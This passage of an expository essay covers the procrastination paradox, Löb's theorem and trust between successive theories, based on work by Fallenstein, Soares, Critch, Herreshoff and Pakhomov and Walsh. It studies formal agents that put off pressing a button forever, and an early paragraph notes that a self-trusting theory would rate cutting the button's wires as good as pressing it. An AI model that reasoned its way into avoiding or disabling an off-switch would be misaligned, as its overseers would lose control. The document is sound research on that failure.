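B(n) follows from Löb's theorem without the agents' rule. Let ψ be the statement "for every n, B(n)". Self-trust gives T the axiom □ψ → ψ, so T proves ψ.

This derivation does not depend on what the agents do. It would work equally well for agents that press at every step, for agents that cannot press, and for a world without a button. It would also work if ψ were the statement that no one ever presses. So when a theory with self-trust proves that someone will press the button, the proof is not evidence about whether anyone will.

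Fallenstein and Soares apply Löb's theorem to the formula "on observation o, action a is at least as good as the fallback action". Their argument for approving a successor relies on the trust schema's axiom for this formula. If the successor uses the same theory, the theorem removes the condition "if provable" from the axiom, leaving the claim that every action, on every observation, is at least as good as the fallback action. T therefore proves that the fallback policy is the worst possible, which allows the agent to replace it with any policy.

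In the button example, the fallback is to press the button. If the agent had a third option, such as cutting the button's wires, T would therefore prove that this option was just as good.

Löb's theorem is therefore enough to rule out self-trust. The button story still matters because its reasoning sounds sensible. Someone who knew only Löb's proof might hope to keep self-trust by forbidding the agent to use sentences like L, which they might naturally regard as a logician's trick that no useful plan requires. Or they might have the agent reject any argument that, like Löb's, would support every other conclusion equally well.

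The button argument would pass both tests. It contains no specially constructed sentence, and its only self-reference is the agent's description of its own program, which a self-improving agent needs. Its steps are about deferring and would not carry over to an unrelated claim. A suggester (the component that proposes actions) could produce the argument just by trying to work out whether waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that one should be wary of accepting plausible reasoning about such agents before a formal version provably works.

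### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that trusting only proofs short enough for a machine to find is not enough to remove the difficulty.

Write □_kφ for "T has a proof of φ with at most k characters". Critch counts characters instead of lines, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that sets the length limit for each k. Critch's theorem then reads as follows, provided that f grows fast enough:

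If T proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then there is a number K such that T proves "for every k greater than K, p(k)".

The proof follows the lines of Löb's, with a limited number of characters for each step. In place of L there is a formula L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g is a smaller limit than f. Each step has a cost:

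- Joining two proofs adds a fixed number of characters.
- Proving in T that a given proof exists takes more characters than the original proof. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional for theorem provers designed to make checking easy.
- The number k itself takes about as many characters as it has binary digits.

Everything has to fit within f(k). It does for all large k, by Critch's estimate of the work checking takes, if f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of the number of digits of k. For small k the proofs may not fit, so the conclusion is proved only for k above K. Critch proves that such a K exists but does not calculate it.

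To apply this to the button, let k be the time step n, let agent n search all proofs of up to f(n) characters, and let p(n) be B(n + 1). Suppose that T's self-trust is limited to proofs the agents can find, so that its axiom is "for every n, if B(n + 1) has a proof of at most f(n) characters, then B(n + 1)". By Critch's theorem, T proves B(n + 1) for every n above some K. From some time onward, the proof for each n has at most f(n) characters, so every agent finds it and defers. T can prove this too, and therefore proves that no one presses after that time. This contradicts what T has already proved, so even this weaker form of self-trust makes T inconsistent.

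The theorem does not imply that every agent with a limited search will procrastinate. If agent 0's limit is too small for it to find the proof that would justify waiting, the chain achieves its goal at the first step, but only because of that limit. Critch does not calculate K, so a designer cannot use the theorem to work out how large a limit would be dangerous.

The assumption must also be a single general statement about all k. For any particular φ and k, every theory considered here already proves "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ", even without self-trust. Only finitely many strings are that short. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ and hence the conditional. If none of them is, T can prove this by checking each string, and the conditional holds because its condition is false. This kind of trust is harmless, but it is of little use to an agent that has to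 obtain it by checking the strings. With 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, and an agent that could check them all would not need to trust its successor's search.

Critch uses the theorem to get a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

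For large enough k, FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself. Each program seems to be waiting for the other to move first, and most expected both to search in vain for a proof and defect. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. Critch's theorem requires exactly this assumption, and T can prove it from the program's code, without any self-trust. The button agents instead respond to a proof by leaving the button alone, so T cannot show from their program that a provable press will happen and needs self-trust to conclude it.

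## What does the agent do if its theory does not trust itself?

Self-trust makes a theory inconsistent, so suppose the designers give it up. Agent n still presses the button unless T proves B(n + 1), but T is now an ordinary theory such as PA or ZFC, which lacks the trust schema for itself and which we assume is consistent. Agent 0 then presses the button.

Step 3 of the five-step proof is no longer available, but this alone does not show that agent 0 presses. The agent defers if T has any proof of B(1), and there might be one that doesn't use self-trust. To rule this out, we need to know exactly how strong a statement B(1) is.

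### The prediction is equivalent to consistency

For every n, T proves B(n) ↔ Con(T), where B(n) is the prediction that someone will press at time n or later and Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent.

One direction is that if B(n) is true, then T is consistent. An inconsistent T proves every statement, including B(1), B(2) and all the rest, so every agent defers, nobody presses the button, and B(n) is false.

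For the other direction, suppose that B(n) is false.

- No agent presses at time n or later. In particular, agent n defers, so T proves B(n + 1).
- T can carry out the short argument above, so it also proves B(n + 1) → Con(T).
- T therefore proves Con(T).
- By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, B(n) is true. T also proves this implication, because it proves Gödel's theorem in the form "if T proves Con(T), then T is inconsistent".

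If T proved B(1), it would also prove Con(T), which a consistent T cannot do. Agent 0 therefore presses the button. The same argument applies to B(2), B(3) and so on, so every later agent would press it as well.

T cannot prove that agent 0 presses. It proves that agent 0 presses if and only if T is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove both. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that agents using PA will press.

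T must be consistent for the result to hold, but it need not be sound. An example is the theory U from the first section, which is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. U proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that no agent ever presses. But U is in fact consistent, so it does not prove B(1), and agent 0 presses. U is wrong about the button here too, but this time the error is harmless, because an agent presses the button if it has no proof that others will.

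If T is also sound, an outside observer can reach part of the conclusion much faster. Agent 0 either presses the button or has a proof of B(1), and whatever T proves is true, so the button gets pressed either way. The procrastinating agent uses the same argument, which is correct when made from the outside. It is a problem only when the agents can use it as a reason to wait. The argument also applies to agents that search only proofs up to a certain length, for which B(n) is no longer equivalent to Con(T).

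### Trust in the button sentence alone

Adding an axiom that T is right only about the button already amounts to adding Con(T). The axiom is that, for every n, if T proves B(n + 1), then B(n + 1) is true. If T is consistent, every B(n + 1) is true, so the axiom holds. If T is inconsistent, it proves B(n + 1) although B(n + 1) is false, so the axiom fails. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove this axiom about itself.

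The agent can use a different theory, T + Con(T), which adds to T the axiom that T is consistent. This theory is consistent whenever T is sound. With it, the agent can trust T about the button and safely leave the button to a successor that uses T.

Consistency also justifies trust in many other statements. Fallenstein applies this to goals like "do not destroy the world", which require that something never happens. If a statement that something never happens were false, it would happen at a particular time, and T could prove this by calculation. T would then be inconsistent if it also proved the statement, so knowing that T is consistent is enough to trust its proof. The button goal instead requires that something happens at some time, and a consistent theory can prove false statements of that kind. Con(T) is enough for B(n) only because of the agents' rule.

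### What the agent loses without self-trust

In Fallenstein and Soares's suggester and verifier design, the argument for deferring also fails when T is ZFC, so the agent takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. They conclude that one can see the Löbian obstacle (the agent's inability to approve a successor by trusting proofs in its own theory) as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox.

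The argument for deferring fails, and even a cleverer suggester could not find one that works, provided that T is consistent and that never pressing has value 0. Suppose the verifier accepted a proof of V(defer) ≥ 1. The agent would then defer at every step and, as in the version with self-trust, T would also prove V(defer) = 0, which contradicts the accepted proof.

The obstacle also blocks good changes. Suppose the agent could replace its suggester with one that finds proofs twice as fast, while keeping the same theory, verifier and fallback. The change is safe, because the new version still needs a valid proof before it departs from the fallback. But the agent cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it, so it has no general argument for the change and keeps its old suggester.

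The agent turns down the button handover because it can't infer that what its theory proves is true, not because it has noticed anything wrong with the handover. It can't make this inference in either case, but with the button this happens to be useful, because the agent presses the button if it doesn't defer. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

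In a different setup, the obstacle can also keep the button from being pressed. Suppose agent 0 cannot reach the button but can switch on agent 1, which can. Agent 1 and its successors use T and follow the usual rule, so agent 1 would press immediately. But agent 0 switches it on only if T proves that the button will then be pressed. This statement is B(1), which T cannot prove, so agent 0 leaves agent 1 off and nobody presses. Agent 0 could switch on a simple machine that always presses, because it can work out what that machine will do, but it cannot rely on one that decides by looking for proofs in T.

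### Trust in a weaker theory

An agent can avoid the obstacle by handing over to a successor with a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA plus the trust schema for PA, let PA+2 be PA+1 plus the trust schema for PA+1, and so on. PA is sound, so the axioms PA+1 adds are true and PA+1 is sound too. The same reasoning applies at every later level.

Suppose agent 0 uses PA+3, agent 1 uses PA+2, agent 2 uses PA+1, and agent 3 and all later agents use PA. Agent n still presses unless its own theory proves B(n + 1).

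From time 3 onward every agent uses PA, so the result about a single theory applies. For n ≥ 3, PA proves that B(n) is equivalent to Con(PA). PA therefore cannot prove B(4), so agent 3 presses.

Agent 2 uses PA+1, whose trust schema includes the axiom "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This is another way of stating Con(PA), so PA+1 proves B(3), and agent 2 defers.

Agent 1 can use the argument from the paradox. Agent 2 either presses the button or has a proof of B(3) in PA+1, and PA+2 trusts PA+1, so the button gets pressed in either case. So agent 1 defers, and agent 0 defers for the same reason.

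| Time | Agent's theory | Does the theory prove a later press? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PA+3 | Yes | Defers |
| 1 | PA+2 | Yes | Defers |
| 2 | PA+1 | Yes | Defers |
| 3 | PA | No | Presses |

All three predictions are correct, and waiting does no harm. Agent 0 can also prove when the button will be pressed. Each of the first three agents defers because a certain proof exists, and PA+3 can verify that proof by calculation. PA+3 also proves that PA is consistent, and hence that agent 3 presses the button. The theory with self-trust proved that the button would be pressed, but not when.

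Agents defer only while the theories after them are getting weaker, not simply because their own theories are strong. If all the agents used PA+3, the single-theory result would apply with T = PA+3, and agent 0 would press immediately. Once a chain settles on one theory for good, the first agent with that theory presses.

Fallenstein and Soares consider the same construction with ZFC as the first theory, T₀. Each later theory adds trust in the one before it. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number that set theorists commonly assume exists in order to show that ZFC is consistent. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times this way. It then has only ZFC and cannot use the argument again.

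They do not find this solution particularly satisfactory. An agent that started with PA+1,000,000 and took one step per second would be down to PA in less than twelve days, even if it never changed anything else about itself.

### Starting from an infinite ordinal

The hierarchy can continue beyond the finite levels if its levels are numbered with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. For any ordinal α above 0, PA+α is PA with trust in PA+β for every β below α. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) uses a definition of the same form for theories that can also talk about sets of numbers.

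An agent that uses PA+ω can hand over to a successor that uses PA+n for any finite n. If n is a million, a million further steps remain. The agent can choose a far larger n, but n must be finite, so the number of remaining steps is limited, as it was for the agent that started with PA+3.

An agent with PA+ω also has to choose n before it hands over. It trusts each PA+n separately, but it cannot prove the general statement that PA+n is consistent for every n. Any proof in PA+ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some PA+n. The general statement would therefore imply that PA+ω is consistent, which PA+ω cannot prove. An agent with PA+(ω + 1) trusts PA+ω, so it can leave the choice of n to its successor.

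Starting at a higher ordinal gives the agents more such choices, but the chain still ends. From ω + ω, the next agent must drop to some ω + n or lower. After at most n more steps the chain reaches ω or lower, and from ω the next agent again has to choose a finite number. No series of ordinals can descend forever, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member and an endless descending series would not. Every chain that starts at an ordinal and goes down at each step therefore reaches PA after finitely many steps, and the agent there presses, provided its successors keep using PA.

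The starting ordinal must be computable, meaning that a program can use ordinary numbers as names for all the smaller ordinals and decide which of two names stands for the smaller one. Without such names, the agents could not write down the axioms of their theories. Pakhomov and Walsh point out that earlier results about such hierarchies in first-order arithmetic, the kind to which PA belongs, depend on the choice of names. They also allow a theory to use a system of names even when it cannot prove that every descent through those names ends. A chain of theories built by counting down ordinals, in which each theory trusts the next, must end whether or not the agents can prove that it will.

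### What each step loses

Trust in a theory yields ordinary mathematics as well as technical statements about consistency, so the levels differ in more than statements an agent could easily do without. Even PA's own induction schema comes from trust in a weaker theory. If one starts with elementary arithmetic, which has very little induction, and adds the trust schema for it, the result is exactly PA. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2022) attributes this result to Kreisel and Lévy.

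Adding trust to elementary arithmetic gives it induction. Suppose that a property holds of 0, and that it holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. Elementary arithmetic can then prove that the property holds of 5 by going from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on. It can do the same for any other particular number, and it can prove that such a proof always exists. Trust lets it go from "for every n, there is a proof that the property holds of n" to "for every n, the property holds of n".

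The step from PA to PA+1 works in the same way, with ordinals in place of numbers. PA proves a form of induction for all ordinals below ω, below ω^ω, below ω^(ω^ω), and below any taller tower. PA can also prove that it has such a proof for every height of tower. Adding trust in PA lets us combine these proofs into induction for all ordinals below ε₀, the first ordinal beyond every tower. Frittaion cites the theorem of Kreisel and Lévy that PA+1 is exactly PA with this induction added.

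*Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) discusses a concrete statement that an agent loses when it goes from PA+1 to PA. The statement is about sequences that start with a number written in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. To get the next number, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 = 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41 and 60, and the numbers keep growing for longer than any computer could follow. The statement, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, is that every such sequence still eventually reaches 0.

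Goodstein's proof replaces the base by ω at every step. The number 4 becomes ω^ω, and 26, which is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2. Changing the base doesn't affect this ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals decrease at every step even when the numbers grow. The sequence must therefore end, for the same reason that the chain of agents does. All these ordinals are below ε₀, so PA+1 can prove that every sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this.

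This can affect what an agent can approve. Consider a machine that receives a number, runs the sequence from that number until it reaches 0, and then presses the button. An agent with PA+1 can prove that the machine will press for every number. An agent with PA can prove this for each particular number, at least in principle, because the run is a finite calculation. But it cannot prove the general statement, so it cannot approve the machine before it knows which number the machine will get.

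Freund's *Slow Reflection* (2016) builds up a similar example, the function F_ε₀, in stages. The first function adds 1 to its input x. Each later one applies the previous function x + 1 times, so for x = 3 the first three functions give 4, 7 and 63. At limit ordinals such as ω, the input determines which earlier function to use. F_ε₀ grows so fast that PA cannot prove that a program computing it always finishes, although it does. Freund notes that PA can prove this once we add the assumption that PA is right whenever it proves a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a calculation can check each pair x and y. Most claims that a program always finishes have this form, so an agent that gives up this assumption can prove such claims about fewer programs.

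The losses do not get smaller for agents that start with stronger theories. By the general form of Kreisel and Lévy's theorem, PA+2 has induction up to ε₁, the next ordinal α after ε₀ for which ω^α = α, and PA+3 has induction up to ε₂. The agent loses one of these levels with each step down the chain. Pakhomov and Walsh find the same pattern for their theories with sets, where each further level of trust leads from one such ordinal to the next.

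The designers might be able to make each loss smaller. Freund shows that between PA and PA + Con(PA) there is a series of increasingly strong theories, one for every ordinal below ε₀. Each includes a weakened consistency statement that covers only "slow" proofs. A slow proof must come with a value of the fast-growing function F_ε₀, and proofs that use more induction need larger values. Agents that relied on such proofs could lose less strength per step, but they would soon need numbers too large for any machine to write down. A chain that descends through these theories must also end, because they are numbered by ordinals.

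## Does the failure disappear if each agent trusts only a different, next theory?

A chain of theories that counts down through the ordinals must end. But suppose there were an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each with the trust schema for the next. Agent 0 uses T₀ and can approve a successor that uses T₁, agent 1 can approve one that uses T₂, and so on. Löb's theorem does not directly rule out such a series, because no theory in it has to trust itself.

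### The simplest endless series

Let Tₙ be PA plus the trust schema for Tₙ₊₁. Each theory is defined in terms of the next, but this is no more circular than the definition of B(n). A single program can print the axioms of Tₙ given n, and those axioms can refer to the same program with input n + 1.

The agents follow the usual rule, except that each now has its own theory. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves B(n + 1), the statement that someone presses at time n + 1 or later.

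Most of the five-step proof carries over. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses or has a proof of B(n + 2) in Tₙ₊₁. If it has a proof, B(n + 2) follows in Tₙ, because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. In either case, someone presses at time n + 1 or later, so Tₙ proves B(n + 1) and agent n defers.

The theories are all different, but the axioms of Tₙ₊₁ refer to Tₙ₊₂ exactly as those of Tₙ refer to Tₙ₊₁. Raising every index by one therefore turns the proof of B(n + 1) in Tₙ into a proof of B(n + 2) in Tₙ₊₁. PA proves this for all n at once, so it also proves that every agent defers and nobody ever presses. T₀ contains PA, so it proves this too. But T₀ also proves B(1), so it is inconsistent, as is every other theory in the series by the same argument.

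### Herreshoff's repair

The contradiction requires a general proof that covers every n. Marcello Herreshoff found a series that keeps the trust at each step but blocks the general proof. It uses ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

if ψ(n), then: if φ(x) is provable in Tₙ₊₁, then φ(x).

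Assume that ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each instance by calculation. So each Tₙ has the full trust schema for Tₙ₊₁, as before. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove that ZF is consistent, so it cannot repeat the argument that ruined the simplest series.

This does not yet show that the new series is consistent. Fallenstein gives a proof for a closely related series, and it works here with small changes. The first four steps take place inside ZF, which cannot rule out its own inconsistency and so can take it as a hypothesis:

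1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. PA can check that ψ(n) is false. The extra axioms of Tₙ all begin with "if ψ(n)", so they add nothing, and Tₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
3. Tₙ₋₁ trusts Tₙ, so it amounts to PA+1, which is PA with trust in PA. Tₙ₋₂ amounts to PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which amounts to PA+n.
4. ZF proves that all these theories are consistent. So if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
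5. Now step outside ZF and suppose that T₀ is in fact inconsistent. ZF can check the contradiction, and by step 4 it then proves that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF is inconsistent, contrary to our assumption.

So T₀ is consistent. The later theories are consistent too, because each Tₙ contains Tₙ₊₁. If Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, and φ follows in Tₙ from its trust in Tₙ₊₁.

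### A consistent theory with a false prediction

The agents still behave as they did before. Each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ and therefore proves B(n + 1), so every agent defers. As a result, B(n + 1) is false for every n, and each theory has proved a false statement about the button without contradicting itself.

The theories also prove, falsely, that ZF is inconsistent, and the button example shows why. If m does not code a contradiction in ZF, PA can check this, so Tₘ trusts Tₘ₊₁ and proves B(m + 1), and agent m defers. PA can carry out this argument for all m at once, so it proves that an agent presses only at a time that codes a contradiction in ZF. But T₀ proves that some agent presses. T₀ therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent, and so does every later theory.

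In any model of T₀, the button is pressed at a nonstandard time. The model resembles the chain that started with PA+3, in which three agents rightly deferred and the fourth, which had only PA, pressed. Trust also ends at a particular time in the model, but that time is the first "number" that codes a contradiction in ZF. An agent with T₀ therefore has a consistent account of how the button gets pressed, but no agent in the actual chain will reach the time of the press.

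### The Procrastination Theorem

Replacing ψ with another condition would not have helped, because the Procrastination Theorem covers every series of this kind. As Yudkowsky states it, if each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next is sound, then every theory in the series has only nonstandard models, so none is true of the ordinary numbers.

The button argument proves this. Suppose a program lists the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on, and each theory has the trust schema for the next.

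1. Since a program lists the theories, "Tₘ proves φ" is an arithmetical statement about m and φ. The diagonal lemma provides a formula B(x) for which PA proves: B(x) holds exactly if there is an m ≥ x such that Tₘ does not prove B(m + 1).
2. Tₙ can run the program to find out which theory Tₙ₊₁ is. It then argues by cases. If Tₙ₊₁ does not prove B(n + 2), then B(n + 1) holds by definition, with m = n + 1. If Tₙ₊₁ does prove B(n + 2), then B(n + 2) holds by trust, and B(n + 1) follows. So Tₙ proves B(n + 1).
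3. This is true for every n. There is therefore no m such that Tₘ does not prove B(m + 1), and B(n) is false for every n.
4. Each Tₙ thus has a theorem that is false of the ordinary numbers, so the ordinary numbers are not a model of it.

The proof does not mention buttons or agents, which only make the formula B(x) easier to understand, so the theorem holds for any such series of theories. The proof also needs very little trust, since Tₙ uses only the axiom about Tₙ₊₁'s proofs of B(n + 2).

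An endless series of theories, each trusting the next, can avoid the inconsistency of a theory that trusts itself, but it must still be unsound. This hardly helps the agents, because the theorem they act on is again false.

### Series that arithmetic cannot define

In the comments under *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a reader objected that the proof in Yudkowsky's note relies on an unlisted assumption that arithmetic can define the series of theories. Fallenstein agreed. Without a definition of the series, there is no formula B(x).

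If the series is definable but not computable, Tₙ may be unable to work out which theory comes next, but the theorem still holds. We can add to every theory all true arithmetical statements up to some fixed level of complexity, high enough to settle which theory is which. Each theory still trusts the next after this addition. If Tₙ₊₁ proves φ using an added truth θ, then without θ it proves "if θ, then φ", and φ still follows from this and the truth of θ. The button argument now shows that each enlarged theory is unsound. Since adding truths to a sound theory leaves it sound, the original theories were unsound too.

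Sound series do exist, however, among those that arithmetic cannot define. Logicians know of a computable ordering that contains endless descents, although no program could find one even with a complete list of the truths of arithmetic. Give each point in this ordering a theory that consists of PA and trust in the theories at all lower points, as in the hierarchy numbered by ordinals. If one of these theories were unsound, it would have to trust an unsound theory lower down, which would have to trust another, and so on. A program with the list of truths could find these theories one after another by searching for their false theorems, and so find an endless descent. No program can do this, so all the theories are sound. Any endless descent therefore gives a series of sound theories in which each trusts the next.

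The objection is therefore correct, but it does not help the agents, because an agent has to write down its successor's theory and no program can pick out the theories in such a series. The reader who raised the objection also accepted that an AI would need a definable series.

The same reader argued that such a series would never be useful, because any computable series of theories can be collapsed into one. Fallenstein answered that T₀ already contains all the others, so the collapse just gives T₀. This does not make T₁ pointless, because an agent with T₀ can build a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀. If the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use a weaker one, there would be a reason not to use any sound theory, since T + Con(T) is always stronger than T.

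### What logicians found about endless descents

Logicians study similar series of theories for reasons unrelated to agents. They can rank theories by strength, for instance by whether one proves another consistent. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, reports that this ranking puts the theories mathematicians use in a single order, with no infinite descending sequence. All known exceptions involve theories built for the purpose, using self-reference and other tricks. Nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" theory, so it is hard to state exactly what needs explaining.

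The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless series of consistent theories, each proving the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that it could. They also showed that, for any such series, PA cannot prove that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

Löb's theorem gives a short proof of this limit. Suppose PA proves that each Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, and let D be the statement that every theory in the series is inconsistent. If PA proves D, then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent and D is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if D is provable, then D". By Löb's theorem PA proves D, and since PA is sound, all the theories are inconsistent.

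The simplest series fails this test because PA can prove from the series' definition that each theory trusts the next. Herreshoff's series passes because its axioms depend on ψ(n).

Pakhomov and Walsh asked how much each theory in an endless series can trust the next before the theories must prove something false. The answer depends on the form of the statements that each theory trusts the next to get right. Logicians classify arithmetical statements by the pattern of "for every" and "there is" in front of a part that a calculation can check.

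| Form of the trusted statements | Example | Can a program list an endless series whose theories are right about all such statements? |
|---|---|---|
| For every x | No alarm goes off at any time | Yes |
| For every x there is a y | A program finishes on every input | Yes |
| There is an x such that for every y | At some time, an agent has no proof that the button will be pressed later | No |

B(n) has the form in the last row, since it is the claim that there is a time m such that, for every number p, p does not code a proof of B(m + 1) in Tₘ. So the button argument already shows that the answer in this row is no. Walsh notes that the result is the best possible for this classification, since the row above allows an endless series.

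Pakhomov and Walsh prove the negative result without a statement like B(n). Suppose that a program lists a series of theories T₀, T₁, and so on, where T₀ proves only true statements of the relevant kind and each theory proves that the next one does too. If we drop T₀, each remaining theory still proves this of the next. T₀ is consistent with this fact because it proves no false statements of the relevant kind. T₀ also proves that T₁ proves only true statements of that kind, so it is consistent that a series of the original kind starts with T₁. Elementary arithmetic plus the claim that such a series exists therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this combined theory is inconsistent, so the claim is false. The button argument also relies on a shortened series being like the original, because agent 1 faces the same kind of future as agent 0.

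The series for the middle row uses a trick much like Herreshoff's. Theory n includes the claim that IΣ₂, a part of PA with limited induction, has a proof p of a false statement of the form "there is an x such that ...", where a calculation can check each x. It also includes the claim that one can build p − n levels of trust above elementary arithmetic, or none if n is at least p. The number of levels drops by one from each theory to the next. No ordinary number is such a p, so the countdown starts from a nonstandard number and never ends. Every theory in the series is false, but none of them proves a false statement of the form "for every x there is a y".

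When agents have a limited search, whether one presses can be calculated, so the prediction that one will press has the form "there is an m such that ...". This is simpler than the prediction for unlimited search, and every statement of this form that the theories in the middle row's series prove is true. Suppose agent n uses theory n of this series, and a program sets the limit on its search. By the usual argument, each theory proves that someone will press later. This time the prediction is true, so infinitely many agents press. They press because the proofs that would lead them to wait are too long for them to find, whatever program sets the limits.

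The definability assumption is not needed when theories can also express statements about sets of numbers. Pakhomov and Walsh consider extensions of ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers whose arithmetical theorems are the same as PA's. They show that there is no endless series of such theories, definable or not, in which each theory proves no false statement of the form "for every set X ..." and proves that the next theory doesn't either. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) restates the proof and the fact it relies on: a theory proves no false statement of this form exactly if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "there is a set X ...". A set of numbers can encode a whole series of theories, so "there is a set that encodes such a series" is a statement of the second form. The proof therefore doesn't need to specify the series, and dropping the first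 theory leads to a contradiction as before.

Trust among many theories is possible as long as no chain of trust goes on forever. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes an infinite family of true theories, arranged in an order with no infinite descending chain, in which each theory expresses the truth of all those below it.

### Fallenstein's series of sound theories

If the theories are to be sound, the agents have to give up some trust. In another note from the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein describes a series, found with Paul Christiano, in which each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom

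if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As in Herreshoff's series, PA can prove the condition for each particular n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The proof that the theories are consistent is also nearly the same. If n were the first number to code a contradiction in ZFC, Tₙ would be equivalent to PA, Tₙ₋₁ to PA + Con(PA), and so on down to T₀.

But here consistency also makes the theories sound. The only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if a certain condition holds. Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so this axiom is true. In Herreshoff's series, the added axioms state that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, which is wrong because Tₙ₊₁ proves the false statement B(n + 2).

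Fallenstein points out that the construction can avoid relying on set theory if we replace ZFC in the condition with T₀ itself. If n were the first number to code a contradiction in T₀, then T₀ would amount to PA with n successive consistency statements added, and that theory would be inconsistent. So anyone who accepts that PA remains consistent however many such statements one adds must also accept that T₀ is consistent.

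Each handover still loses something, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. But the loss is smaller than in the chains that counted down from PA+3 or PA+ω. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly how far along the ordinals its induction reaches. This ordinal never increases from one theory in the series to the next, and it cannot decrease forever, so it eventually stops changing. An agent that starts at that point can hand over to any number of successors whose theories all have the same ordinal. Fallenstein thought it an obvious conjecture that every theory in the series has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

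### Goals for every time and goals for some time

If a consistent theory proves that something never happens, the proof can be trusted, because the theory could also prove any exception by calculation and would then contradict itself. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ has the trust schema for Tₙ₊₁, restricted to statements of the form "for every x" whose individual cases can be checked by calculation. This is enough for goals of the form "at every time, the bad event has not happened".

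An agent can use this restricted schema to approve a successor. It must trust a claim such as "if the successor takes action b, the world is never destroyed". Fallenstein requires that a calculation can check whether the successor takes b and whether the world has been destroyed before a given time t. This holds if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before t. The whole claim then has the form "for every time t", so the schema covers it.

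The restricted schema does not cover "at some time, the button is pressed". If this statement is false, no calculation about particular times can disprove it, so a consistent theory could still prove it. Fallenstein's theories are sound, so they never prove false statements, but Tₙ proves only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. A goal with a deadline, such as "the button is pressed before time 1,000", is safe again for agents with a limited search, because a calculation up to that time would disprove the statement if it were false.

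Agents using Fallenstein's theories would still get the button pressed under the original rule. If every agent deferred, T₀ would have proved B(1) even though B(1) was false, which is impossible because T₀ is sound. So at least one Tₙ does not prove B(n + 1), and agent n presses the button because it has no proof that a later agent will.

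## Which assumptions does the argument need, and which step is at fault?

A theory that trusts itself can't be used to test the argument's assumptions, because it proves every statement. Its agents can prove that waiting is harmless whatever the goal and the button are like. Herreshoff's endless series of theories provides what the test requires, which is agents with consistent theories who still put off the button forever. Agent n uses the theory Tₙ, which trusts Tₙ₊₁ and therefore proves B(n + 1), so every agent defers.

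The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the setup alone.

| Assumption | Change | What the agents then do |
|---|---|---|
| Time has no end | A press counts only up to time 3 | Agents 0, 1 and 2 defer, and agent 3 presses |
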